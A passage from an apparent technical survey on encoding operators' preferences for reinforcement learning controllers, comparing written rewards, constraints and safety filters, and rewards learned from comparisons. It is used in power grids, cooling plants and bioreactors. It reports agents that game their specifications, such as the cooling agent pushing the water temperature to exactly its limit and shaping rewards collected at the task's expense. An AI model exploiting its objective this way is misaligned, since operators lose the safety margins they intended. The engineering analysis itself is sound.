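With $c = 20$, the agent should accept an overload 5% of the time. For a normal distribution this means staying 1.645 standard deviations below the limit, which gives a margin of 8.2 MW and a target of 91.8 MW.

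The designer can also work backwards from an operator's habit to the value of $c$ that would justify it. An operator who habitually keeps 15 MW clear is staying three standard deviations below the limit, where the chance of an overload is about 0.13%. That habit is optimal only if $c$ is about 740. Instead of accepting the 15 MW margin unexplained, the designer can now ask the operator whether a megawatt of overload is really 740 times as bad as a megawatt of delivery is good. The operator may say yes, since an overload can trip the line, or may decide that the habit is too cautious.

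Another possible answer is that the designer has the wrong standard deviation. If the real figure is 10 MW, a margin of 8.2 MW fails about 21% of the time. The table compares four margins with $c$ fixed at 20.

| Margin (MW) | Overload chance, deviation 5 MW | Expected reward, deviation 5 MW | Overload chance, deviation 10 MW | Expected reward, deviation 10 MW |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 60.1 | 50% | 20.2 |
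| 8.2 | 5% | 89.7 | 21% | 68.6 |
| 15 | 0.13% | 85.0 | 6.7% | 79.1 |
| 16.4 | 0.05% | 83.6 | 5% | 79.4 |

The operator's habit wastes 4.7 points if the designer's estimate of the errors is right, but if the errors are twice as large, the habit is almost optimal and the designer's margin loses more than 10 points. An operator would also choose a margin of 15 MW if $c$ were only about 15 and the standard deviation were 10 MW, so we can't tell from the habit alone whether the operator fears overloads more than the designer does or just trusts the forecast less. Writing the penalty for overloads into the reward makes it visible, but the margin still depends on how well the simulator represents error.

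A similar problem ended a run on the real TCV machine. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to plan shutdowns that stay clear of several instability limits. One plan looked safe as long as the plasma stayed exactly where it should. In the experiment, a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the vertical instability grow about ten times faster, and the operators lost the plasma. Wang and colleagues then added random gap errors to the training, and a later run had similar errors without the same rise in instability. These are only two runs, and other parts of the plan had changed too, but the explanation is convincing because similar errors had such different effects.

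### Shaping rewards

Designers also add reward terms to make a task easier to learn, such as a small reward for each step towards the goal. This practice, called reward shaping, is risky because the agent may collect these rewards and neglect the task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* recommends shaping methods that guarantee *policy invariance*, meaning that the same policies are best with and without the extra reward.

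Potential-based shaping gives this guarantee. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, and pays the agent for the discounted change in potential at each step. Over a run of $T$ steps, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every run, the shaping adds only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return. No action can change the starting state, so the shaping cannot affect which policy is best.

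This makes potential-based shaping safe, but also prevents it from adding a preference. Suppose the potential is higher when the grid is closer to the reference topology. The agent gains points when it closes a coupler and loses them when it opens one, so the best policy keeps the grid away from the reference topology for as long as it would without shaping. To change that, the designer has to add an ordinary penalty for each step spent away and decide how large it should be.

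In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a controller with a reward that consists entirely of such a difference: the drop in the plasma's height error at each step, $r_t = |Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|$. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the first error minus the last, so a plasma that bounces around for most of the run would earn as much as one that settles immediately, if both end at the same height. Discounting removes the tie by making early corrections worth more than late ones.

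The reward has no term for how hard the controller works the coil, yet the agent used relatively low coil voltages. In one simulated test, its typical voltage was 24.4 V, against 35.7 V for the machine's usual controller and 37.7 V for a third controller whose objective did include a penalty for coil effort. In seven representative runs on the real machine, the agent also used less effort than the usual controller, with similar accuracy. EXL-50U's operators were lucky to get the low effort they wanted without anyone writing it into the reward, and a designer who needed low effort would be unwise to count on that.

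Some operator preferences are hard to classify as goals or as hints about how to reach them. The driving audit advises designers to reward outcomes, not ways of achieving them. Its example is a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A reward for staying near the reference topology might also be a hint, if operators like that state only because it is usually secure. The agent should then be free to leave it when another state is more secure. But if operators also value the state because they know how it behaves, familiarity is itself an outcome and belongs in the reward. Designers need to ask whether familiarity matters to operators before they choose a weight.

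### Preferences in prose

Operators usually state their preferences in sentences, and a language model can turn sentences into scores. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, tried this on the problem of setting generators to meet demand cheaply within the grid's limits. Their reward is

$$r_t = \beta\, r_t^{\text{env}} + \alpha\, S_t, \qquad r_t^{\text{env}} = -\Big(W_{\text{gen}}\, C_t + \sum_k W_k\, \lambda_k^t\, v_k^t\Big)$$

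The environment reward, $r_t^{\text{env}}$, subtracts the generation cost $C_t$ and the violations $v_k^t$ of limits on line loading, voltage, reactive power and how fast generators change output. The $W$ terms are fixed weights, and the $\lambda$ terms are multipliers on the violations. $S_t$ is the language model's score.

At regular intervals during training, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 receives the state of the grid, the agent's action and the result. It scores them against written rules that put safety first, and the system reuses that score until the next judgement. The system prepares a summary for a human expert if violations are severe or repeated, if scores stay low, or if a score does not fit the physical result. The expert can correct the score or rewrite the scoring instructions. The language model and the expert take part only in training, so they do not slow the agent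 down in use.

Tu and colleagues tested three versions on standard grids with 30 and 118 buses (connection points). The violation rate is the share of checked limits that the agent broke.

| Training reward | Cost, 30 buses | Violation rate, 30 buses | Cost, 118 buses | Violation rate, 118 buses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Environment reward only | 577 | 7.41% | 212,000 | 9.61% |
| With language model | 555 | 4.26% | 142,000 | 9.33% |
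| With language model and expert | 613 | 2.53% | 178,000 | 8.29% |

On the small grid, the language model's scores cut violations by more than 40%, and the expert's corrections reduced them further. On the larger grid, the full method lowered the violation rate by only 1.3 percentage points, about as much as the standard deviation of the results. Compared with using the language model alone, adding the expert's corrections also raised costs by 10% on the small grid and 25% on the larger one. The added safety may justify the extra cost, but even the safest agent broke about one limit in forty on the small grid and one in twelve on the larger one.

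The evidence is thin. Tu and colleagues used one random seed and ten test episodes, so a different seed might have changed the ranking. The test also measured cost and physical limits, which the environment reward already covered. It therefore shows that the scores helped the agent obey written limits, but provides little evidence about the rules that nobody could put into a formula. The best sign of a wider benefit is that on a sample day the agent trained with the expert's corrections kept the voltage at one bus further from its lower limit.

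This method also loses some of the visibility that makes written rewards attractive. An operator can read the rules, but how much they count against money depends on $\alpha$, $\beta$ and how the language model tends to score. Tu and colleagues do not report $\alpha$, $\beta$ or how often the expert stepped in.

AI developers also write preferences in prose for their own models. Anthropic uses the constitution it published in January 2026 to train Claude. Microsoft was not yet using its draft code of conduct in training when it published the draft in September 2026, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

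### Auditing the prices

Critics of hand-written rewards can reply that a visible formula may still contain trade-offs that nobody would accept. The strongest evidence is the audit in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. For nine of the published rewards, the researchers could calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes a higher total.

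They then worked out how much risk each reward would tolerate. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip and $p$ the probability of arriving safely. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1 - p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose a reward function gives a car 10 points for a successful 10 km trip, −90 for a trip that ends in a crash and 0 for staying parked. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of a successful trip is $p = 0.9$, or nine successful trips for each crash. Even with this crash penalty, a car that crashed once every 95 km would score as well on average by driving as by staying parked.

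Even under the most cautious of the nine published rewards, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The designers of the other eight may have kept the crash penalty low because an agent that faces a huge penalty while it still drives badly may learn never to move. The researchers suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

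Defenders of written rewards can take the audit as support, because it exposed the bad trade-offs with a few lines of arithmetic. The researchers were checking others' published work, but a designer could do the same arithmetic before training an agent. An auditor can run the same checks on a reward that an agent has learned from people, but in a hand-written formula the auditor can usually trace a bad trade-off to a particular weight and correct it. Designers can also use people's comparisons of behaviour to repair the formula.

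These audits work best where people agree. Almost everyone would rather leave a car parked than crash it, but experienced operators could reasonably disagree about whether a line needs 8 or 15 MW of margin. An audit also depends on which comparisons the auditor chooses. The driving audit checks for missing attributes, but someone still has to think of them. An auditor who compares grid plans only by cost and overloads could approve every weight in the reward without noticing that it omits how far the agent has moved from the switching states its operators know.

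## The case for constraints and backup controllers

A weighted reward lets the agent trade any preference against the others, so a large enough saving can always outweigh some loss of safety margin. Many control engineers think that some requirements should never be traded away, including a minimum margin and a way back to a safe state. They would take these out of the reward and treat them as constraints, which the agent must meet no matter how much reward it could earn by breaking them.

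Operators already rely on limits for much of their work. The N-1 rule, for example, sets no amount of money that would justify breaking it. A separate constraint also lets engineers check an agent's actions while it runs, whereas a reward term affects the agent only in training. As the review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out, penalties in the reward give no hard guarantee at each decision.

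### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process gives each step a cost $c$ as well as a reward $r$. The cost might be the number of megawatts by which a line exceeds its limit. The agent must find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return that keeps the expected total cost within a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

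Most learning algorithms can only maximise a single number, so designers turn the constraint into a penalty that adjusts itself. Marzari, Donti and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, describe the usual method, which uses a Lagrangian. If $J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ the expected total cost, the agent maximises

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

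The multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on the cost, which training adjusts to fit a budget the operator chooses. Training improves the policy at the current $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ if the cost is over budget or lowers it, but never below zero, if the cost is under budget.

The power line from the previous section shows how a fixed budget differs from a fixed penalty. The flow had a standard deviation of 5 MW, and each megawatt of overload carried a penalty of 20 points. The best margin was 8.2 MW, which gives an average overload of about 0.104 MW. An operator who set 0.104 MW as the budget would get the same margin, and $\lambda$ would settle at 20. If the standard deviation doubles and the penalty stays at 20, the margin grows to 16.4 MW, but the average overload also doubles. If the budget stays the same instead, the margin grows to about 19.2 MW and $\lambda$ rises to about 37.

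But the budget limits only an average. A policy that causes one severe overload every hundred days can meet the same budget as one that causes a slight overload every day. Discounting makes this worse, because an overload late in a run uses up less of the budget than an early one. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that most power-system constraints must hold at every instant. They class the Lagrangian among the methods that encourage an agent to respect a limit but can't guarantee it. Some agents in *RL2Grid*, for example, broke their limits more severely after constrained training.

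Supporters of written rewards can also point out that penalties and constraints are sometimes equivalent. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a large enough linear penalty gives the same solution as a hard constraint in convex problems, provided that some solution meets the constraint. But the designer has to know how large the penalty must be, and choosing switches on a grid is not a convex problem.

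### Masks and shields

Designers can enforce a limit at every step by restricting the agent's choices. An action mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The ETA factory's designers used one to keep each heat and power unit running for at least three hours. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) used a fixed layer in occupied housing that rejected any thermostat setting below 17°C proposed by the learned policy.

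Masks are simple when the limit concerns the action itself. A limit on line loading or water temperature is harder to enforce because it concerns what happens after the action. For these limits, a shield predicts the result of each proposed action and replaces the action if the result would be unsafe. The simplest shields predict only one step ahead, which is often not far enough.

### States that are already lost

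A system can meet all its constraints now and still have no way to avoid breaking one later. For example, a car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not crashed, but it cannot brake in time. Schoellig and colleagues therefore distinguish between meeting the constraints now and being in a state from which the system can keep meeting them.

The definition needs three ingredients. Let $f(x, u)$ be the state that follows when the controller takes action $u$ in state $x$, and let $g(x, u) \le 0$ mean that the state and action are within limits. Let $S_f$ be a set of safe states in which a simple, known controller can keep the system indefinitely. A state $x$ is *recoverable* within $T$ steps if there are actions $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$ such that

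$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \qquad g(x_i, u_i) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } i < T, \qquad x_T \in S_f$$

These actions are a recovery path. If someone supplies $f$, $g$ and $S_f$, a computer can test whether the agent has the way back that the operator wants.

A hypothetical tank overflows if its level goes above 100. Water flows in at 20 units per step, and the valve can cut this by at most 5 units per step. If the controller starts closing the valve now, the next four steps add 15, 10, 5 and 0 units, for a total of 30. A tank at 70 will therefore fill to exactly 100 without overflowing. Above 70, an overflow is certain, even though the tank may still be almost 30% empty.

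If the agent proposes to leave the inflow at 20 for one more step, the tank will gain 20 units before the valve starts to close. The proposal is safe only if the new level is at most 70, so a safety system must block it whenever the current level is above 50. The table gives the same calculation for lower inflows.

| Inflow in the last step | Added while stopping | Highest recoverable level | Highest level at which the agent may repeat the inflow |
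|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| 15 | 15 | 85 | 70 |
| 10 | 5 | 95 | 85 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 95 |

A one-step shield would fail here. It would let the agent keep the inflow at 20 until the level passed 80, because until then the next level is at most 100. By that time, it's too late to keep the level from exceeding 100.

### The predictive safety filter

A predictive safety filter looks for a recovery path before it lets an action through. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one to work with any reinforcement learning algorithm. When the agent proposes an action $u_{\text{agent}}$, the filter solves

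$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{agent}}\|$$

subject to the conditions for a recovery path from the present state. If some path begins with the agent's own action, the filter passes that action unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that does begin one. If the filter can't find a new path at all, it follows the rest of the last path it found. As long as the model is accurate, the system always has a way back.

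The filter has to find only one path at a time. Engineers could instead calculate every recoverable state in advance, but Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which makes this impractical for large systems.

Another tool, the control barrier function, controls how fast a system approaches its limits. The designer defines a measure of remaining margin, $b(x)$, that is zero or more in safe states, and allows an action only if

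$$b(x_{k+1}) \ge b(x_k) - \alpha\big(b(x_k)\big)$$

If $\alpha$ returns a fifth of its input, the system can use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin in each step, so it approaches the limit more and more slowly. Many operators would call this caution. But the designer must choose $b$ carefully. For the tank, $b$ can't be just the free space, because that ignores the water that will arrive while the valve closes.

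For a grid, $S_f$ could be the reference topology with N-1 security, but searching in real time for a safe switching sequence back to it would be demanding.

### DeepMind and Trane's cooling system

DeepMind and Google tested constraints in real buildings with Trane, which supplies building-management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that controlled two chiller plants, which make cold water for cooling air. One plant served a university campus and the other a complex with shops, flats and a clinic.

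The reward at each five-minute step was the negative of the energy used. Everything else the building managers wanted went into 59 constraints on the agent's actions and 24 on later sensor readings, such as water temperatures. The action constraints masked out the actions they prohibited. For the sensor readings, the agent used ten neural networks to predict the energy use and the most extreme value of each constrained reading over the next 15 minutes.

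At each step the agent considered up to 100,000 actions. For a reading with an upper limit $u$, it kept only the actions that satisfied

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\alpha$ was 1. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6°F. If the standard deviation is 0.3°F, the sum is 44.9°F and the action stays. If it is 0.5°F, the sum is 45.1°F and the agent discards the action. Among the remaining actions, the agent usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for uncertainty. About 5% of the time it tried a promising but uncertain action in order to learn.

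This rule creates a safety margin that widens when the agent is more uncertain. However, the margin covers only uncertainty that shows up as disagreement among the ten networks. The networks were all trained on data from the same plant, so they could all make the same error. An operator's fixed margin would still give some protection in that case.

The agent took control only after an operator of the building-management system flipped a switch. Control went back to Trane's rule-based system if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or could not find a permitted action. Either Trane or DeepMind could turn the agent off if uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the agent could resume.

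In three-month live tests at two sites, the agent used about 9% less energy than the rule-based system would have used at one site and about 13% less at the other. It met the constraints about as often as the rule-based system did. Neither met them all the time, partly because some constraints were too tight.

### What the managers could and could not specify

Luo and colleagues considered giving each violation a penalty but found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" from people. This supports using constraints, since the managers could at least state limits, though with difficulty. They could easily judge whether a particular situation broke a constraint, but they had never had to list all their constraints in advance with mathematical precision. One temperature limit, for example, depended on six other quantities through nested minimums and maximums.

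The first list of constraints also needed a lot of revision. Some constraints conflicted, and at certain steps they ruled out every action. The constraints also sometimes barred the agent from sensible actions that Trane's controller took. The engineers found these problems by comparing the agent's decisions with those of Trane's controller, then worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

The engineers also wrote rules for how many chillers to run, rather than leaving that decision to the agent. A chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off the agent would have had to predict whether the others could cope for the next two hours. Its remaining decisions needed only 15 minutes of foresight. The engineers had too little time to test how much each adjustment contributed, so the results are evidence for the whole arrangement, including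 the hand-written rules and human supervision, rather than for the discard rule alone.

### Cooling systems since 2022

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from DeepMind and Trane as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The best later result comes from *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025), which reports that its controller cut cooling energy by 14–21% during 2,000 hours of experiments in a large working data centre without breaking a safety or operational constraint.

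An agent can break a limit that is only a weighted term in its reward. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025) gave their agent no credit for saving energy until it had met two high-priority limits. Other limits only had weights in the reward. Over a two-month evaluation, the agent used 28% less electricity than the existing rules, but it broke one of the weighted limits, the minimum load on a running chiller, more often than the rules did. The breaches were short and happened when little cooling was needed, so an operator might accept them, but nobody had decided in advance that they were acceptable.

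Some recent systems put more of the protection outside the learned part. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling controller with a safety envelope that contains no learned components. One of its rules stops a valve from moving more than ten percentage points in five minutes, but this does not guarantee the temperature of a guest's room. If the measured rate of violations reaches 60%, the system automatically takes control away from the agent. Many hotel managers would probably find that threshold too high. So far the agent has run only in shadow mode, on 104 units, where the system records its recommendations but does not carry them out.

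Trane has also been developing a controller that plans ahead with a learned model of the building. By the company's own figures, early tests showed savings of up to 19% (Trane Technologies, August 2026).

### A shield for the power grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, April 2026) applies a two-layer controller to the Grid2Op simulator. A learned policy proposes either disconnecting a line or doing nothing. A run-time shield then simulates the next step and, if any line would exceed 98% of its limit, replaces the proposal with doing nothing.

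Malik trained the policy on a 14-substation grid and tested it there after forced line outages. He then tested it, without retraining, on a larger grid with 59 lines. Each run lasted up to 200 steps, or about 17 hours. The table also includes simpler controllers with a single learned layer.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
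| Outages, training grid | One layer, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Outages, training grid | One layer, shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Outages, training grid | Two layers, shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Unseen grid | One layer, no shield | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Unseen grid | One layer, shield | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Unseen grid | Two layers, no shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Unseen grid | Two layers, shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

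After outages, the shield tripled the survival time of the one-layer controller. Lines still reached an average peak of 114%, although the shield was supposed to veto anything above 98%. This was probably because its best alternative was to do nothing, which does not relieve an overload that is already developing.

Malik attributes the controller's success on the unseen grid to its combination of two layers and a shield, but the one-layer controller without a shield also survived every step there and had almost the same peak loading. The shield did help the two-layer controller, whose peak loading was 98% without it. The paper also gives two different veto thresholds and still contains instructions for finishing the draft, so these figures need independent confirmation.

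### Learning to recover, and checking the result

When nobody has a good model or a backup controller, an agent might learn how to recover. In *Recovery RL* (2020), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues trained one policy for the task and another for getting out of danger. A learned critic estimated the risk that an action would lead to a violation, and the recovery policy took over when the risk was too high. This avoids specifying $f$ and $S_f$, but it gives up the guarantee, because both the critic and the recovery policy can be wrong.

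Marzari and colleagues' more recent method, ε-retrain, gives a single policy extra practice in dangerous situations. Whenever the agent violates a preference in training, the method stores the state just before the violation, usually with a small region around it. Each later run starts from one of these stored states with probability ε, and otherwise from a random state, with ε falling as training goes on.

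ε-retrain worked well for simulated robots with a speed limit. With one standard Lagrangian algorithm, a hopping robot broke its constraint in 57% of training steps, and adding ε-retrain cut this to 4%. On a power-network task, however, the same change raised violations from 44% to 59%. Marzari and colleagues say that the extra practice during grid instability eventually helped the agents manage the network better. This trade-off is reasonable in a simulator but would be unacceptable for an agent learning on a live grid.

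They also used formal verification to check how well the trained robots avoided collisions. The designer specifies a region of possible sensor readings and the speeds that would be safe there. A program then calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs the neural network could produce for any reading in the region. If the whole range is safe, the policy passes for every reading in the region, including those no test run produced. If not, the program splits the region into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each. Eventually it can report what fraction of the region leads to unsafe outputs.

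In one of the three regions they checked, this fraction was 0.59% for a standard algorithm and 0.22% with ε-retrain, but a different algorithm got slightly worse, from 0.8% to 1%. Such a check can also cover behaviour over time. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, certified that a trained policy would keep a simulated home within its constraints, with a margin of 2.003°C. These proofs are stronger than test runs, but each covers only the preference someone wrote down.

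### Finding the constraints

Critics of constraints often point out that a shield does nothing about a preference nobody has named. Proponents of the next position try to infer constraints from data. Safety engineers have an older answer, hazard analysis, a structured way of asking what could go wrong. In one version, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start with the losses people want to prevent and work back to the conditions and control actions that could cause them.

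Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted this method for learned policies. Their example is a simulated drone delivering packages in a forest. They first listed losses, such as injury or property damage, and then hazards, such as flying within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. Next they divided the mission into phases. For each kind of action, such as avoiding an obstacle, they asked what would happen if the drone failed to do it, did it unnecessarily, did it too early or too late, or stopped too soon. They then tested the policy to see which of these failures occurred and why.

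With one tree and no wind, the drone reached its target in all 20 test flights, but it broke the 0.25-metre rule on the way. An evaluation that counted only successful flights would have missed this. Wind exposed a more obvious weakness:

| Wind speed (m/s) | Successful flights |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 m/s around obstacles like those in training. An operator can apply this constraint without knowing anything about neural networks, but it allows a failure in one flight out of 20, which many operators would not accept. The paper also proposes more training in wind and a new reward penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but does not report whether these worked.

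Hazard analysis can miss hazards, and it takes time. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts studying a reinforcement learning system for insulin dosing met every two weeks from February to August 2023 to produce two analyses. That is a modest amount of work for a nuclear plant, but a lot for a small factory's heating system.

A recovery requirement, which asks for a path back to a known safe state, can shorten the list of constraints because the operator does not have to foresee every way of getting into trouble. The limits along that path still have to be right, and the requirement does not help an operator who simply wants the plant to behave in a familiar way.

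### Agents that run along the limit

An agent gets no extra reward for staying further inside a constraint than it must. In terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a constraint raises the lowest value an attribute omitted from the reward function can take, but optimisation may still push the attribute down to that value.

DeepMind's agent did something like this with the cold-water supply, which had an upper limit of 45°F. At times one chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the sensor that measured the supply. Warmer water takes less energy to make, so the agent learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the agent's useful discoveries, and it did satisfy the constraint as written. But if the supply sensor was the faulty one, the water was 2°F over the limit.

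Operators who want lines to stay below 90% of their limits can set the constraint at 90% instead of 100%. This works for a minimum margin, but it gives the agent no reason to leave a larger one, even when doing so would barely reduce its reward. A designer can add a small reward for margin beyond the minimum, so that the agent can trade only this extra margin for other rewards.

Staying at the boundary can also make a controller erratic. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) notes that commands can fluctuate rapidly between the agent's proposed actions and those the filter allows. The filter's calculation therefore includes a penalty for sudden changes in commands. In a plant, such switching would wear out equipment and make the controller harder for operators to follow.

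### When the model is wrong

A filter's guarantee depends on its model. Suppose the tank's valve has become stiff and can cut the inflow by only 4 units per step instead of 5. Shutting off an inflow of 20 now adds 16, 12, 8 and 4 units, or 40 in total. A filter that still assumes 5 will let the agent keep the inflow at 20 when the level is 50. The level then rises to 70, and it will reach 110 even if the valve closes as fast as possible.

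The usual remedy is to plan for error. The 2018 filter predicts a range of possible states that widens with each step, and it tightens the limits so that the real system stays within them with a chosen probability. In the tank example, a cautious designer could assume from the start that the valve can pass only 4 units per step. The filter would then intervene above 40 instead of 50, and the operator would lose some usable capacity whenever the valve was working properly.

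Even then, real conditions can fall outside the range. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that minor deviations from the model can make a filter fail. They add a second calculation that always has a solution, because it allows temporary constraint violations and steers the system back to states where the normal filter works. For an operator, this is much better than a filter that stops producing outputs, although a tank may spill some water during a violation.

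Many backup controllers don't depend on a prediction. At the ETA factory, the rules took over once the buffer tank's temperature had left its permitted range, so no model error could prevent the handover. The drawback is that such a backup starts late. A heating network can tolerate being slightly too cold for a while, but in a system that can become unrecoverable before it breaks a limit, the backup may take over too late to help.

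## The case for learning the preferences from operators

Written rewards and constraints both require someone to state what operators want. But operators often recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it, as DeepMind and Trane found when they asked building managers for constraints. Supporters of learning from operators conclude that an agent should infer preferences from operators' judgements and actions.

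Operators provide four kinds of evidence about their preferences. Their choices between two stretches of behaviour show which trade-offs they would make. Their logs and demonstrations show how they run the plant themselves. Profitable actions that they consistently avoid suggest unwritten constraints. When they override an agent, they mark a particular decision as unacceptable.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

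In the usual method, a person watches two short recordings of an agent, called segments, and chooses the better one. A neural network then learns a reward function $\hat r$ that would explain many such choices. Most studies connect the reward to the choices with the Bradley-Terry model. If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the total learned rewards in segments $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the probability that the person prefers the first is

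$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}, \qquad \hat R_i = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^i, a_t^i)$$

If the network gives one grid plan a total of 3 and another a total of 1, it predicts that an operator will choose the first plan 88% of the time. If the totals were equal, it would predict each choice 50% of the time. When the operator chooses the second plan, training lowers the first plan's total and raises the second's.

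Comparisons can therefore provide the prices that designers struggle to elicit, without anyone asking operators for them. Suppose operators choose a plan with 15 MW of safety margin as often as one with 5 MW that costs €200 less. If the plans are otherwise alike, the model will estimate that the extra 10 MW is worth about €200 to them.

### A process expert and a bioreactor

Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026) tried this in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, on a simulated reactor in which microorganisms make penicillin. The controller adjusts the feed of nutrients (the substrate) to make as much penicillin as possible in a fixed time, while keeping the concentration of microorganisms (the biomass) below 3.7 mol/L so that they get enough oxygen. Gerold and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a controller that plans ahead using a model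 of the reactor, and limited the training data so that the network had room to improve.

A real process expert then compared pairs of ten-minute segments. Gerold and colleagues noticed patterns in the expert's choices, such as preferring a segment that stayed within the biomass limit to one that broke it. They turned these patterns into rules that labelled the clear cases automatically, which brought the total to 2,133 comparisons. The table shows results for the best agent from each kind of training, tested from 100 starting conditions. The return measures penicillin and smooth control, with no penalty for violations.

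| Controller | Average return | Limit violations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original planning controller | 116.2 | 0 |
| Neural-network copy, before fine-tuning | 96.4 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned on a written reward | 108.9 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on preferences, 10-minute segments | 106.8 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on written reward plus preferences | 110.1 | 0 |
| Preferences only, 5-minute segments | 101.7 | 0 |
| Preferences only, 20-minute segments | 111.5 | 283 |
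| Preferences only, mixed lengths | 108.4 | 0 |
| Preferences applied directly to the policy | 112.2 | 1,857 |

The expert's preferences improved the copy, though slightly less than the written reward did. Combining the two gave the highest return without violations. The combination also filled a gap in the written reward, which ignored the amount of substrate. Some agents had got stuck overfeeding the reactor, which slows growth, so Gerold and colleagues included recordings of those agents in the comparisons, and the learned rewards then penalised overfeeding. But the differences in return are small, and the return covers only goals the designers had already written down.

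The length of the segments had a larger effect. When an expert rejects a ten-minute segment because it broke the limit, the label does not show which minute was at fault. With five-minute segments, the learned reward marked the limit more clearly and began to fall slightly before it. The labelling rule penalised only actual violations, so this early fall may just be the neural network smoothing out a sharp change rather than a safety margin.

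The last row of the table comes from a method that skips the reward and makes the policy's actions more like those in the preferred segments. Kumar and co-authors argue for working directly on the policy because errors can compound when designers first learn models of reward and cost and then train an agent on them. In the bioreactor, though, direct training produced an agent that exceeded the limit in about 12% of time steps. The excess was small, averaging 0.016 mol/L, but the agent would still have failed an operator who wanted it to stay a margin below the limit.

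### Do people judge the reward or the choices?

The Bradley-Terry formula above assumes that people judge a segment by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside it. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people may instead judge a segment by its *regret*, meaning how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, set out both models. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. If outcomes are certain and later rewards are not discounted, the regret of a segment that starts in $s_1$ and ends in $s_{\text{end}}$ is

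$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_1) - \Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

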